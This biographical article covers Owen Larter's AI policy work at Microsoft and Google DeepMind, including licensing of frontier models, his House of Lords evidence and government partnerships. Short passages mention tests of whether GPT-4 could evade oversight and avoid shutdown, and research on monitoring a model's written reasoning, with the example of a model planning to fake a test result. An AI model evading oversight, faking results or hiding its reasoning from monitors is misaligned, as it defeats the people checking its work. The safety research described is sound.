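# Owen Larter: career and public positions on AI policy at Microsoft and Google DeepMind

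## From Labour politics to Microsoft, up to 2022

Owen Larter is Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. He worked in Labour Party politics in Britain before spending 11 years at Microsoft, where he helped build the company's policy team for advanced AI. He held the Google DeepMind post in June 2026, when he appeared on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare, to discuss how AI companies arrive at their policies (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

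"Frontier" in his title refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did a single task. As Larter uses the term, a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Lawmakers usually need a firmer definition, such as a fixed amount of computation used in training, so the word can cover different models in a speech and in a statute.

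A policy head at an AI company deals mainly with governments. The job is to explain to ministers, legislators and regulators what the company's systems can do, argue for some rules and against others, and relay officials' concerns to colleagues. *Owen Larter*, a profile from the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that holds conferences on international affairs, gives the fullest list of his present duties, which range from regulation in the US, the UK and the EU to partnerships with governments. The post matters because only a few companies build frontier models, and officials who want to regulate those models get much of their knowledge from the companies, often through people like Larter.

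Some of those officials now work at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the power to block a release. No such institute existed when Larter began working on AI. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

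Setting a company's own safety rules is different work from public policy. It involves deciding which tests a model must pass before release, and what happens if the model turns out to be good at, say, helping people make weapons. At Google DeepMind, the vice president Tom Lue oversees both, but Stanford's *Tom Lue* lists public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance" as separate teams. Larter's title puts him on the policy side. He can explain and defend the company's safety rules before a parliament, and he may well influence them, but his title doesn't mean he writes them.

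His career in outline:

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| Before Microsoft, years unknown | Work for the Labour Party, in the office of "a Minister for Justice" and on campaigns |
| About 2014 or 2015 | Joins Microsoft as a UK government affairs manager |
| Some time between 2016 and 2020 | Senior Manager in Microsoft's Global Government Affairs team |
| About 2020 | Moves to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
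| 2023 | Director of public policy in that office |
| By December 2025 | Joins Google DeepMind |

### Was he a government official?

The most detailed account of Larter's years before Microsoft is World Affairs' *Owen Larter*, an undated speaker biography from his time at the company. It covers his political career in one sentence, which mentions the Labour Party, the office of "a Minister for Justice" and several campaigns, including one connected with the 2016 London mayoral contest. He also advised start-ups in financial services and "reg tech" (software that helps firms comply with regulation), and sat on the advisory board of a London school. The biography gives no dates for these last two roles, and he may have held either alongside another job.

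This is the source of the common description of Larter as a former UK government official. The description may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. Labour was out of office from May 2010 to July 2024, and by then Larter had been at Microsoft for most of a decade. If he worked for a Labour minister in government, he did so before May 2010. If that minister was in the Ministry of Justice, which was created in May 2007, he did so between those two dates. If he did the job after May 2010, his "minister" was a shadow minister, an opposition politician who follows and criticises a government department but has no power over it and no civil servants.

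Staff profiles quite often blur the line between government and opposition advisers. In government, a "special adviser" holds a formal post as a temporary civil servant. But *Jack Stenner*, the Mayor of London's profile of a former City Hall director, uses the same title for Stenner's work from 2013 to 2015 for Sadiq Khan, who was then in opposition as Shadow Secretary of State for Justice. World Affairs names neither the minister nor the mayoral candidate Larter worked for, so it gives no evidence that either was Khan.

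Even a date before 2010 wouldn't settle whether Larter was a government official. A minister who is also a member of Parliament has civil servants in the department and political staff outside it. Only the civil servants are government officials, though special advisers fall somewhere in between. World Affairs introduces the passage with "worked for the Labour Party", which sounds more like a political job than a civil service one. No available source names the minister, gives the years or says who paid Larter's salary, so the evidence supports only "former Labour Party aide".

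The dates of the mayoral campaign are also hard to reconcile. World Affairs places Larter's campaign work before Microsoft, and Londoners voted on 5 May 2016. But in April 2023 the moderator of a panel on Canadian AI policy introduced him as "an eight-year vet of the company" (Public Policy Forum, *Let’s Ask AI How Not To Leave Canada’s AI Industry Behind*, 2023). Eight full years would mean he started by April 2015. The Ditchley Foundation's profile gives 11 years at Microsoft, and he had moved to Google DeepMind by December 2025, so 11 full years would mean he started by December 2014. On either count, he had been at Microsoft for at least a year when London voted.

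The accounts may be compatible, because the contest for Labour's nomination began long before the election. *Who's who on Team Sadiq* (Eaton, 2015) reported that Khan had launched his bid nine days earlier, on 13 May 2015. If Larter worked for one of the contenders that spring and joined Microsoft in the summer, World Affairs has the order right, and "eight" and "11" are both rounded up slightly. Or he may have helped a campaign in his spare time after joining Microsoft, and whoever wrote the biography simplified the order of events. None of the three profiles gives the year he joined. The best estimate is late 2014 to mid-2015, though the 11 years fit better with an earlier date in that range and the campaign with a later one.

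### Government affairs and A Cloud for Global Good

Larter's first job at Microsoft was in its UK government affairs team, where, according to World Affairs, he led on cybersecurity and data protection. He then moved to the Seattle area, where Microsoft has its headquarters, and joined the Global Government Affairs team as a senior manager. There he led on A Cloud for Global Good, a programme advising governments on policy for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power from large data centres over the internet.

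Microsoft launched the programme in 2016 with a book of recommendations, during a week of meetings with customers and government leaders where it also promoted its European cloud business. The revised edition, *A Cloud for Global Good* (2018), draws on about a year of further talks with governments, businesses and civil society, and has an introduction by Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer. Larter's role in the programme makes the book good evidence of what he was presenting to governments in those years, but its opinions are Microsoft's and no chapter bears his name.

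It argues from history that the countries that benefited most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that passed enabling laws early. Britain had modern property rights and patents, and then the 1833 Factory Act, which made it illegal to work small children for long hours. On this view, good regulation builds trust, and trust lets a technology spread. The theory is convenient for a company that sells the technology, since it implies that regulation helps sales. But it isn't an argument against regulation, and Microsoft did ask for new laws.

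Its boldest request was a Digital Geneva Convention, a legally binding treaty on how states behave in cyberspace. States would promise not to attack systems that civilians depend on, such as hospitals and electricity companies, and not to hack the private accounts of journalists or of citizens involved in elections. They would not insert or demand "backdoors", hidden ways into mass-market products, and they would have a clear policy on software flaws, with a strong presumption in favour of telling the maker. Microsoft also wanted a forum where governments and companies could present technical evidence of who was behind an attack and have other experts review it, since such a treaty is worth little if nobody can show who broke it.

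Microsoft asked governments to avoid laws that forbid storing or processing data abroad, or that require the use of domestic cloud providers. There is a public case for this, since small firms gain from cheap services across borders and conflicting national rules cost them more than they cost large firms. Microsoft also had a clear interest of its own, because such laws would have kept it out of some markets or made it build data centres it didn't need.

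The chapter on AI is the mildest of the three. Its seven recommendations include keeping up a broad dialogue, encouraging the use of AI in every sector, paying for training and research, creating shared public data sets, and spreading good practice through industry-led groups such as the Partnership on AI. None calls for a regulator, tests before release or official permission to build anything. Microsoft's reason was that AI was "still at a nascent stage of development".

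Larter's later statements on AI have more in common with the book's cybersecurity chapter. In that chapter, Microsoft advised governments to write rules about outcomes, because rules that prescribe techniques soon go out of date. For example, a rule should require a company to control access to its critical systems but let the company decide whether to use two-factor authentication. Microsoft also pointed governments to existing guidance, in particular the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Larter applied much the same reasoning to AI on the Canadian panel in 2023. He wanted regulation built on "flexible processes" for finding and reducing risks, and he recommended NIST's newly published AI Risk Management Framework, which companies could use immediately while legislators were still at work.

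The Ditchley Foundation lists Larter as a co-founder of the Aspen Institute's NextGeneration Network, a network of young leaders. According to the Aspen Institute's *NextGen Network*, the institute's international partners launched it in 2018 with support from Microsoft. Its first project, in 2020, was about AI. Members asked how to manage disruption at work, how to "deliver ethical AI in society" and how to use AI on social problems. A second project, in 2022, was about relations between Europe and the United States. The reports from these projects are collective work, and it's unclear how much Larter shaped either one.

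### The Office of Responsible AI

Larter said on the 2023 panel that he had been in Microsoft's responsible AI team for about three years, which means he joined around 2020. The Office of Responsible AI was still new then. Natasha Crampton has led it as Chief Responsible AI Officer since 2019, according to *Natasha Crampton*, a conference profile from Asia Tech x Singapore.

The office has both internal and external roles. Internally, it turns Microsoft's AI principles into rules that product teams have to follow. The main set of rules is the Responsible AI Standard, which applies to any Microsoft team that builds or deploys AI. At a May 2021 panel transcribed by Brookings (2021), a Microsoft speaker whose job included writing the Standard said that the first version came out in 2019, "with an eye to learning". Central groups set common requirements, and people inside the engineering and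 sales teams were responsible for meeting them. Teams also have to complete an impact assessment for their AI systems. By April 2023 Microsoft had published both the Standard and the assessment, and Larter told the Canadian audience that it had done so partly to show that it was "walking the walk".

Larter handled the office's external policy work. According to an interview in Technology Record (2023), this work aimed to help shape new laws, norms and standards, and to share with governments what Microsoft had learned from its own rules. The World Economic Forum's profile of Amanda Craig, the general manager who leads the Responsible AI Public Policy team, adds that the team wants "interoperable" policy. Larter explained on the panel that countries needn't have identical laws, but their core concepts should fit together because companies develop and use AI across borders. By June 2023 he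 was Director of Responsible AI Public Policy, the title he used on *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI* (Larter, 2023), slides he prepared for an audience interested in technical standards.

The people who wrote Microsoft's internal rules and the people who lobbied governments worked in the same office, a closer arrangement than Google DeepMind's separate teams. This gave Larter something concrete to show legislators and gave Microsoft a reason to prefer laws that resembled its existing practices. His praise for Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act fits that pattern. He called the bill "a really good starting point", chiefly because it relied on processes for identifying and reducing risk, which is roughly what an impact assessment is. His fellow panellist Chris Barry, the president of Microsoft Canada, was the one who raised the bill's criminal penalties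 and the need to strike a balance.

On that panel, Larter put harms from particular uses of AI first. For example, a biased system might help decide who gets credit or a university place. He wanted regulation for such "high-risk" decisions, which he thought society already understood fairly well. He also discussed the security and competitiveness of democratic countries, and the effect on jobs and schools. He focused more on what people do with a system than on how capable the underlying model is. A month later, Microsoft published a proposal to license the most capable models.

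## Microsoft's case for licensing frontier models, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft proposed licensing on 25 May 2023 in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Brad Smith. Developers of very capable models would need licences, as would the operators of the data centres that train and run them, and a new government agency would oversee the licensing. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) linked the idea to testimony that Sam Altman, chief executive of Microsoft's partner OpenAI, had given to a US Senate subcommittee earlier that month. Microsoft's 2018 advice to governments on AI had not called for a regulator.

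Larter was presenting the paper within weeks, and the last part of his June 2023 slides carries its title. He explained the proposal at more length on 14 November 2023, when he gave evidence on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. Rob Sherman, a vice president of policy at Meta, sat beside him. Meta, the company behind Facebook, let outsiders download its Llama models. The transcript, published as the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), records Larter's own words, though he was speaking for Microsoft throughout.

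### The three-layer approach

Larter's main idea was that the rules for AI should follow the way companies build it, in three layers.

The top layer is applications, the products that people use. He wanted each sector's existing regulators to enforce existing law at this layer, with safeguards that depend on the use. A program that recommends music would need fewer safeguards than one that helps decide who gets a loan.

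Larter wanted to require licences only for frontier models that were more capable than those of the day, where the extra capability might bring serious risks. The licence would require a developer to test the model thoroughly before release, including by "red teaming" (attacking it deliberately to find its weaknesses), and fix any problems it found. The developer would also have to protect the model from thieves who might misuse it, and keep sharing information with governments and others about how the technology was working.

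The bottom layer is infrastructure, the supercomputers on which developers train and run these models. Operators of these supercomputers would also need licences and very good security. Microsoft also argued that if an AI system controlled an electricity grid and the application's safety measures failed, people could still stop the system at a licensed data centre.

OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4, then the company's best model, on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. Microsoft then sold access to the model through its cloud service. Customers sent text to GPT-4 over the internet and received its output without holding a copy of the model. GPT-4 would have needed no licence, because it was one of the models that existed at the time. But suppose OpenAI had trained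 a much stronger successor in the same way, and a British bank wanted to use it to assess loan applications.

Microsoft, as operator of the Iowa site, would first need a licence for the supercomputer. OpenAI would then have to test the new model for dangerous abilities, secure it and report to governments. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had already tested whether GPT-4 could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that it couldn't. The bank would need no AI licence, but would answer to its usual regulators under the laws on lending, data protection and discrimination. If the system unfairly turned down applicants from one ethnic group, those laws would apply even if the model had passed every test of whether it could help with weapons.

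Microsoft's *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*, a British version of the paper, proposes stricter terms than those Larter described. A licence would cover only permitted uses of a model, in a licensed data centre, with monitoring after release. Data-centre operators would also have to comply with export controls. Larter didn't mention these company positions to the Lords.

Larter also didn't say which body would issue licences in Britain, or how anyone would measure whether a model had gone beyond the capabilities of 2023. Sherman complained in the same session that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was. A licence that depended on passing tests would also be limited by the quality of those tests. Larter himself said that safety work had to catch up with the technology, and he asked how one could design effective evaluations of highly capable models. The government's chief scientific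 adviser told the same inquiry that AI had no tests comparable to even the first stage of a drug trial.

In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park two weeks before Larter gave evidence, Microsoft (2023) argued that licensing would help improve practices, because regulators and licence holders could regularly assess which ones worked and exchange the results. As with Canada's AI bill, Microsoft was asking for a law that resembled what it already did. In 2021, it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models above certain capability thresholds, including GPT-4, before their release.

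### Meta's objection and the comparison with audits

In the example above, every licence goes to Microsoft or its closest partner. Sherman objected to this kind of advantage. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he broadly agreed with Larter, but that rules requiring approval in advance suit companies the size of Microsoft and Meta, which can afford the overhead. Smaller companies can't, so licensing would limit competition.

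His alternative was for companies to assess their own models before release and meet further requirements for any model above a set threshold. They would document all this but wouldn't need the government's permission first. He said proposals in the EU worked roughly like this.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a member of the committee, asked whether there could be something in between, like the rules for company accounts. She pointed out that the government doesn't sign off every company's annual report, but companies have to show in a standard way that their figures are accurate. Sherman said that was exactly right. Industry and governments would agree on standards, companies would document that they had met them, and a regulator could check afterwards.

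Both systems involve tests before release, but under a licence the government must approve the release, while under Sherman's plan the company goes ahead once its paperwork is done. Checking afterwards works tolerably well for accounts, because a company can correct false ones. It works less well for a model that helps people make weapons, particularly if thousands of people have already downloaded it. This is probably the best argument for licensing, but Larter didn't make it. Harding put her follow-up questions to Sherman, and nobody asked Larter to respond. He spoke again a few minutes later, about liability, and didn't return to the subject.

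Sherman's objection looks fairly weak at the frontier. The research group Epoch told the inquiry that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years, and a company with that much to spend can afford a licence application. The objection gets stronger as costs fall. Sherman noted that Llama's first version needed a great deal of computing power at its release, but outside developers soon had it running on a laptop. If the licensing threshold stayed at 2023 capabilities, it would eventually cover cheap models from small firms. Raising it with the frontier would exempt small firms, but also models that had been dangerous enough to license a few years earlier.

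Meta also had an interest, because it published models for anyone to download. A company that does this can hardly promise to protect those models from theft, so Larter's security condition would in effect have banned open release of any licensed model.

### Open models and the recall question

Larter had doubts about openly releasing the next generation of frontier models, which someone might misuse for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon more easily. He didn't oppose open models in general, and he expected a mixture of open and closed models to continue. He said that Microsoft contributed to open-source software, had released some models openly, and owned GitHub, where programmers share much open-source software.

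Larter became firmer about open-sourcing highly capable models as the session went on. He began by saying there was "a conversation to be had" about openness and security. By the end he thought it "may likely not be appropriate" to open-source highly capable models that posed a significant risk. The Bishop of Leeds had asked him whether open or closed models were safer for the UK, and he said that it depended on the risk. Sherman's position was closer to Larter's than one might expect. He said that Meta wasn't dogmatic about openness and had held back some voice-generation technology.

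The chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, then asked whether a company could stop or recall a model that turned out to be unsafe, as with any other product. The games site PC Gamer reported that Sherman hadn't answered directly and that Larter "did not respond at all". The description of Sherman is partly fair, since he never gave a plain yes or no, but the article makes Larter sound more evasive than the transcript does. Sherman said that it depended on the technology and how people were using it, that the main safeguard was to think about safety before release, and that companies building on a model could adjust it and filter its output. The chair then said she was conscious of time and asked to move on unless Larter had something really different to add. He replied, "Please." The article mentioned that the session was short of time, but not that the chair had offered to move on.

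Larter could have spoken up, as he had just before, when he asked to add a point on misinformation. He could reasonably have answered that customers reached GPT-4 through Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could cut off their access, but no company can recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Liability and copyright

Harding also asked who should be liable when something goes wrong, since several companies may have contributed to one product. Larter wanted responsibility at every stage. He said the developer of a model should be open about what it can and can't do, and the companies that use the model should answer for where they use it. He gave the example of Microsoft's "transparency notes", which describe a system's limits and unsuitable uses for customers.

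This division of duties is sensible, but it doesn't settle who pays for the damage. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on its inquiry, quotes Microsoft's written evidence that developers could not reduce the risks of the many later uses of which they had "little visibility". It also quotes the opposite worry from Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT, who feared that her firm would be held accountable for a model when it had no idea what data had gone into it. Larter's transparency notes would help BT understand the model, but they might also make it easier to hold BT accountable, because a customer that has read the warnings has less of an excuse.

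The sharpest exchange of the afternoon was about copyright. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. British law let people mine text and data without permission for non-commercial research, and the government had recently abandoned a plan to extend this to commercial use. Lord Foster of Bath asked whether a company that trains a model for profit on copyrighted work should pay the owner.

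Larter replied that a model learns associations between ideas and is "not necessarily sucking anything up from underneath". He said that if it produced something that infringed copyright, that needed to be dealt with. He said that the EU, Japan, the United States, Israel and South Korea all had some form of exception for text and data mining. A British government review led by Patrick Vallance had recommended clarifying that the UK had one too, and Larter supported this. He also said Microsoft had promised to take on the legal risk if someone sued a customer over material made with its Copilot tools.

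Foster pointed out that this promise was about using a model, while his question was about making one. He asked twice more whether creators should be reimbursed. Larter first said that models need large data sets to work well and safely, then went back to discussing the EU and Japan, without ever answering yes or no. His support for an exception implies that he didn't think the law should require reimbursement, because an exception lets developers use works without the owner's permission. Microsoft had been more direct in writing, where it said that mining "publicly available and legally accessed works should not require a licence". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* reported that both witnesses seemed to want UK law changed. Larter called this "clarifying", which is accurate if Microsoft was right about the existing law. Publishers thought Microsoft was wrong,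 so they saw the exception as a new right for AI companies.

Larter's last argument to Foster was about competition. He said that only very large companies would be able to train models if training data became too hard to get. That is a fair point, but Sherman had made much the same argument against licensing a few minutes earlier, and Larter had not answered it.

### Safety institutes and compatible rules

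Britain's AI Safety Institute was less than two weeks old when Larter gave evidence, and the United States had announced its own. He called the British institute an important step and welcomed the plan for the two to work together. As he had on the Canadian panel, he said he wanted the key parts of each country's rules to be "interoperable". He thought Britain could lead this work, as it had on financial regulation, and he saw the institutes and the G7 group of large economies as the places to do it.

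He didn't explain how institutes that test models would lead to compatible licences, but the most likely way is through shared tests. If the British and American institutes measured dangerous capabilities in the same way, a developer could use one set of results in both countries, even though neither institute could grant or refuse permission. Microsoft wanted an AI system certified as safe in one country to be able to qualify in another. It compared this with aviation, where common international standards mean that an aeroplane doesn't need refitting halfway between London and New York.

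### What the committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses. The report cited Larter as an advocate of different rules for each layer, but it didn't fully adopt his position or Sherman's. It recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. The government should also have powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model from the market and order websites to take it down. The recommendation doesn't mention licences. As Sherman wanted, developers wouldn't need permission in advance, but the government could still stop a release, which is the main purpose of a licence.

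The recall powers were a response to the chair's question. The committee had found that the government had few ways to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model. It also drew on Harding's comparison, proposing accredited standards and private auditors like those in finance. The committee opposed extensive legislation solely on language models for the time being because it considered the technology too new, though the powers it wanted would presumably need some legislation.

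The committee was more worried about market power than Larter had been. It called the risk of "regulatory capture", in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control, "real and growing". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own stake in the matter, had warned it about a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies. The committee asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy, measure how new rules affected competition, and avoid stifling low-risk open models. In a Lords debate on the report that November, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell asked for an assurance that safety tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

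The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee firmly opposed the AI companies on copyright. It thought it unfair for them to use other people's work commercially without permission or payment, and it told the government not to wait a decade for the courts. The government's response disappointed the committee. In a letter released in May 2024, Stowell called ministers' reluctance to act "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee found in 2026 that the threat to creators came from widespread unlicensed use of their work, and that copyright law wasn't out of date. The lawyer Sabesh Asokan explains in *House of Lords committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright* that it also rejected an exception for commercial text and data mining. Larter had backed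 this kind of exception.

### Did Microsoft keep the proposal?

Microsoft continued to support licensing for at least the rest of 2023. In Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (September 2023), Smith backed a plan from the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licences under an independent oversight body. In October the company told the British government that it supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime", and in November Larter argued for licensing before a House of Lords committee. The British version of *Governing AI* is undated, but it probably appeared in November or later, because it describes commitments on protecting elections that Larter told the committee were a few days old.

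Microsoft's paper for Britain shows signs of a softer position. In the May 2023 original, Microsoft said that powerful models would need "new regulations and licensing". The matching sentence in the paper for Britain mentions only new regulations, and the passage no longer calls for a new agency. This may have been tact, since the British government had decided to rely on its existing regulators. The paper still includes licences in its table of proposed rules and in its plan for a voluntary G7 code, which countries would then write into their own systems. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept the proposal after that.

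## Google DeepMind's agreements with governments and safety institutes, 2025 to 2026

Larter had left Microsoft for Google DeepMind by 10 December 2025, when *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) announced an agreement with the British government. Larter was one of the four signatories, and this is the earliest dated evidence of him at the lab. His 11 years at Microsoft suggest that he moved during 2025.

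According to the Ditchley Foundation, Larter's team runs Google DeepMind's agreements with governments, which aim to speed up the use of AI in public services and important industries and to prepare states for much more powerful systems. His work on regulation includes technical standards, which he explained to Allen in *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*, a podcast from a Washington think tank.

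Tom Lue, the vice president who oversees public policy, is a lawyer and former acting general counsel of the White House budget office, according to Stanford. Séb Krier leads policy development and strategy. He previously headed regulation at the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*, so his time as a British official is much better documented than Larter's. Google's global affairs organisation, led for years by Kent Walker, handles lobbying and policy for the whole company.

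Larter probably still has the post, since no available source reports him leaving. The latest dated evidence is his podcast appearance with Frazier on 2 June 2026. On 5 August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the lab's longtime leader, Demis Hassabis, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become the lab's chair. Neither man mentioned Larter or the policy team.

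### The British memorandum

The agreement that Larter helped announce is a memorandum of understanding between Google and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The main terms of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) are these:

| Area | Google DeepMind's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | May offer engineers; will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google Cloud | Explores uses across departments |
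| Schools | Will seek to develop a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum | Sets expectations for safety in education |
| Science | Gives UK researchers priority access to its scientific models | Works with the lab on obstacles to automated laboratories and on choosing useful data sets |
| Security | Gives the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) priority technical access to frontier models | Exchanges technical information and does joint research |

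The memorandum is not legally binding. It lasts 36 months and commits neither side to spend money. If Google stopped giving British scientists priority access in 2027, DSIT could complain but couldn't force it to resume. The government gives up little in return, since Google gets no formal advantage in competing for public contracts and DSIT can still buy from others. Google may gain an advantage later, because a department that has spent three years building tools on Gemini could find it expensive to switch.

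In the post Larter co-signed, Hassabis and colleagues said Google DeepMind would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. The memorandum mentions only joint support for automated laboratories in general. The company has therefore promised the new laboratory publicly, but DSIT has no special claim on it.

The post also offers some evidence that AI helps public services. A tool called Extract, which uses Gemini, turns an old planning document into digital data in 40 seconds, a job that can take a person two hours. Teachers in a Northern Ireland pilot saved an average of 10 hours a week. In a trial in Britain, students who had short AI tutoring sessions supervised by a teacher were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than students who had only human tutors. These results are encouraging,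 but the co-signatories call the tutoring trial exploratory, and quick digitisation doesn't show that councils make better planning decisions.

On security, the memorandum covers tests of individual models and an exchange of information between Google DeepMind and UK AISI. They are to share information on what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, as well as on economic effects and new security risks. Google DeepMind will also work with the government to find and fix weaknesses in national computer systems. But the memorandum doesn't define "priority" access or say how long before a release UK AISI should receive a model.

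### The same programme in India and Korea

The co-signatories hoped the British agreement would be "a blueprint for other countries". By February 2026 Google DeepMind was calling the wider effort National Partnerships for AI. Larter's team leads the lab's government partnerships, but he did not sign the Indian or the Korean announcement.

India came first, on 18 February 2026, during a global AI summit there. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) promised Indian researchers training, hackathons and access to scientific models through a national research foundation. One of the models, AlphaGenome, helps scientists understand how mutations in DNA affect genes. Google DeepMind would also work with Atal Tinkering Labs, a network that serves more than 10,000 schools, to help build an AI assistant for students. A private publisher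 would add codes to two million textbooks, which students could scan to open a version of Gemini set up for that book.

The largest sum in the announcement, $30 million for scientific projects, was open to applicants worldwide. Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, a repost of an interview Larter gave that week, mentions a smaller grant of $50,000 to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay for processing health policy documents in Indian languages. Google also has a commercial interest in Indian schools, because India already led the world in daily use of Gemini by students.

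The agreement with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT followed on 27 April. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), Google would set up an "AI Campus" in its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers could work with its staff and use its scientific models. Google DeepMind would begin by exploring projects with Seoul National University, the research university KAIST and three government-backed centres for AI in biology. It was also exploring internships for Korean students.

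Security gets less attention in the Korean and Indian announcements than in Britain's. The Korean one has a single sentence about working with Korea's AI Safety Institute on research and best practices, and it doesn't mention access to unreleased models. The Indian one has nothing on government testing, although the programme's stated principles include security. Google DeepMind also lists partnerships with Singapore and the US Department of Energy, and most of those projects are also about using AI, for example to detect scams or speed up science. The programme looks mainly like a way to spread the lab's technology, except in Britain, where safety research is also a large part of the agreement.

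### Research with the UK AI Security Institute

A day after the first post, Larter and his colleague William Isaac announced a separate memorandum with UK AISI on research, in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The lab had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, when Larter, then at Microsoft, welcomed its creation. Under the memorandum, the lab and the institute would also share models, data and ideas, and publish together.

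Their first subject is chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model working on software writes that it will fake a test result, a person or another program can catch it before the damage is done. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, and training can make it less accurate. Staff from Google DeepMind, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on a paper whose title describes the method as "fragile".

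The second subject is "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms a person's wellbeing. For example, a chatbot might keep a lonely user company every evening, as asked, and leave that user more isolated after a year. A test of whether the model obeys instructions would not detect this.

For the third subject, the economy, the researchers will simulate real tasks from people's jobs. Experts will check and score the tasks, and the researchers will then sort them by features such as complexity, to help predict AI's long-term effect on employment.

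UK AISI's announcement of the same agreement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, names written reasoning and economic effects as initial areas, but not social and emotional effects. The list may be incomplete, but the evidence for a joint programme on social and emotional effects comes only from Google DeepMind.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Isaac and Larter wrote that the lab had partnered with UK AISI since the institute began "to test our most capable models". They didn't say whether the tests took place before release, which had been the central question in a public dispute four months earlier.

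At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. It agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in the assessment. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the missing report two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published a short report on 16 April and a 17-page document with specific evaluations on 28 April. The longer document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

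In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental". The company wanted feedback from limited use and would publish its safety results when the model was ready for full launch. TIME reported that Google had by then already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so the release was not the small trial that would have made this excuse reasonable.

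On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories, who later numbered 63, include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures. One is the Bishop of Leeds, who had questioned Larter about open models in 2023. The signatories wanted the lab to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers, with dates.

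A company spokesperson replied that the lab was keeping its public commitments. The spokesperson said models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But the company told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release.

The complaint is strongest on disclosure. Google had promised to explain the role of governments, didn't answer direct questions about it in April, and confirmed UK AISI's involvement only in August. The claim that Google broke its promise on testing is weaker, because the company said it had done its own tests before release and the commitments asked companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of violating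 only the "spirit" of that promise. Google's reply mostly addressed whether outsiders had tested the model, but the signatories also wanted to know who had tested it and when.

There is no evidence that Larter had any part in the release or the reply, or that he had joined the lab by then. The post he co-signed in December partly met one of the parliamentarians' requests. In it, Isaac and Larter named three outside groups, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, that test the lab's models, including the newer Gemini 3. They gave no testing dates and didn't mention the complaint.

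### What voluntary testing can and can't do

On 5 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

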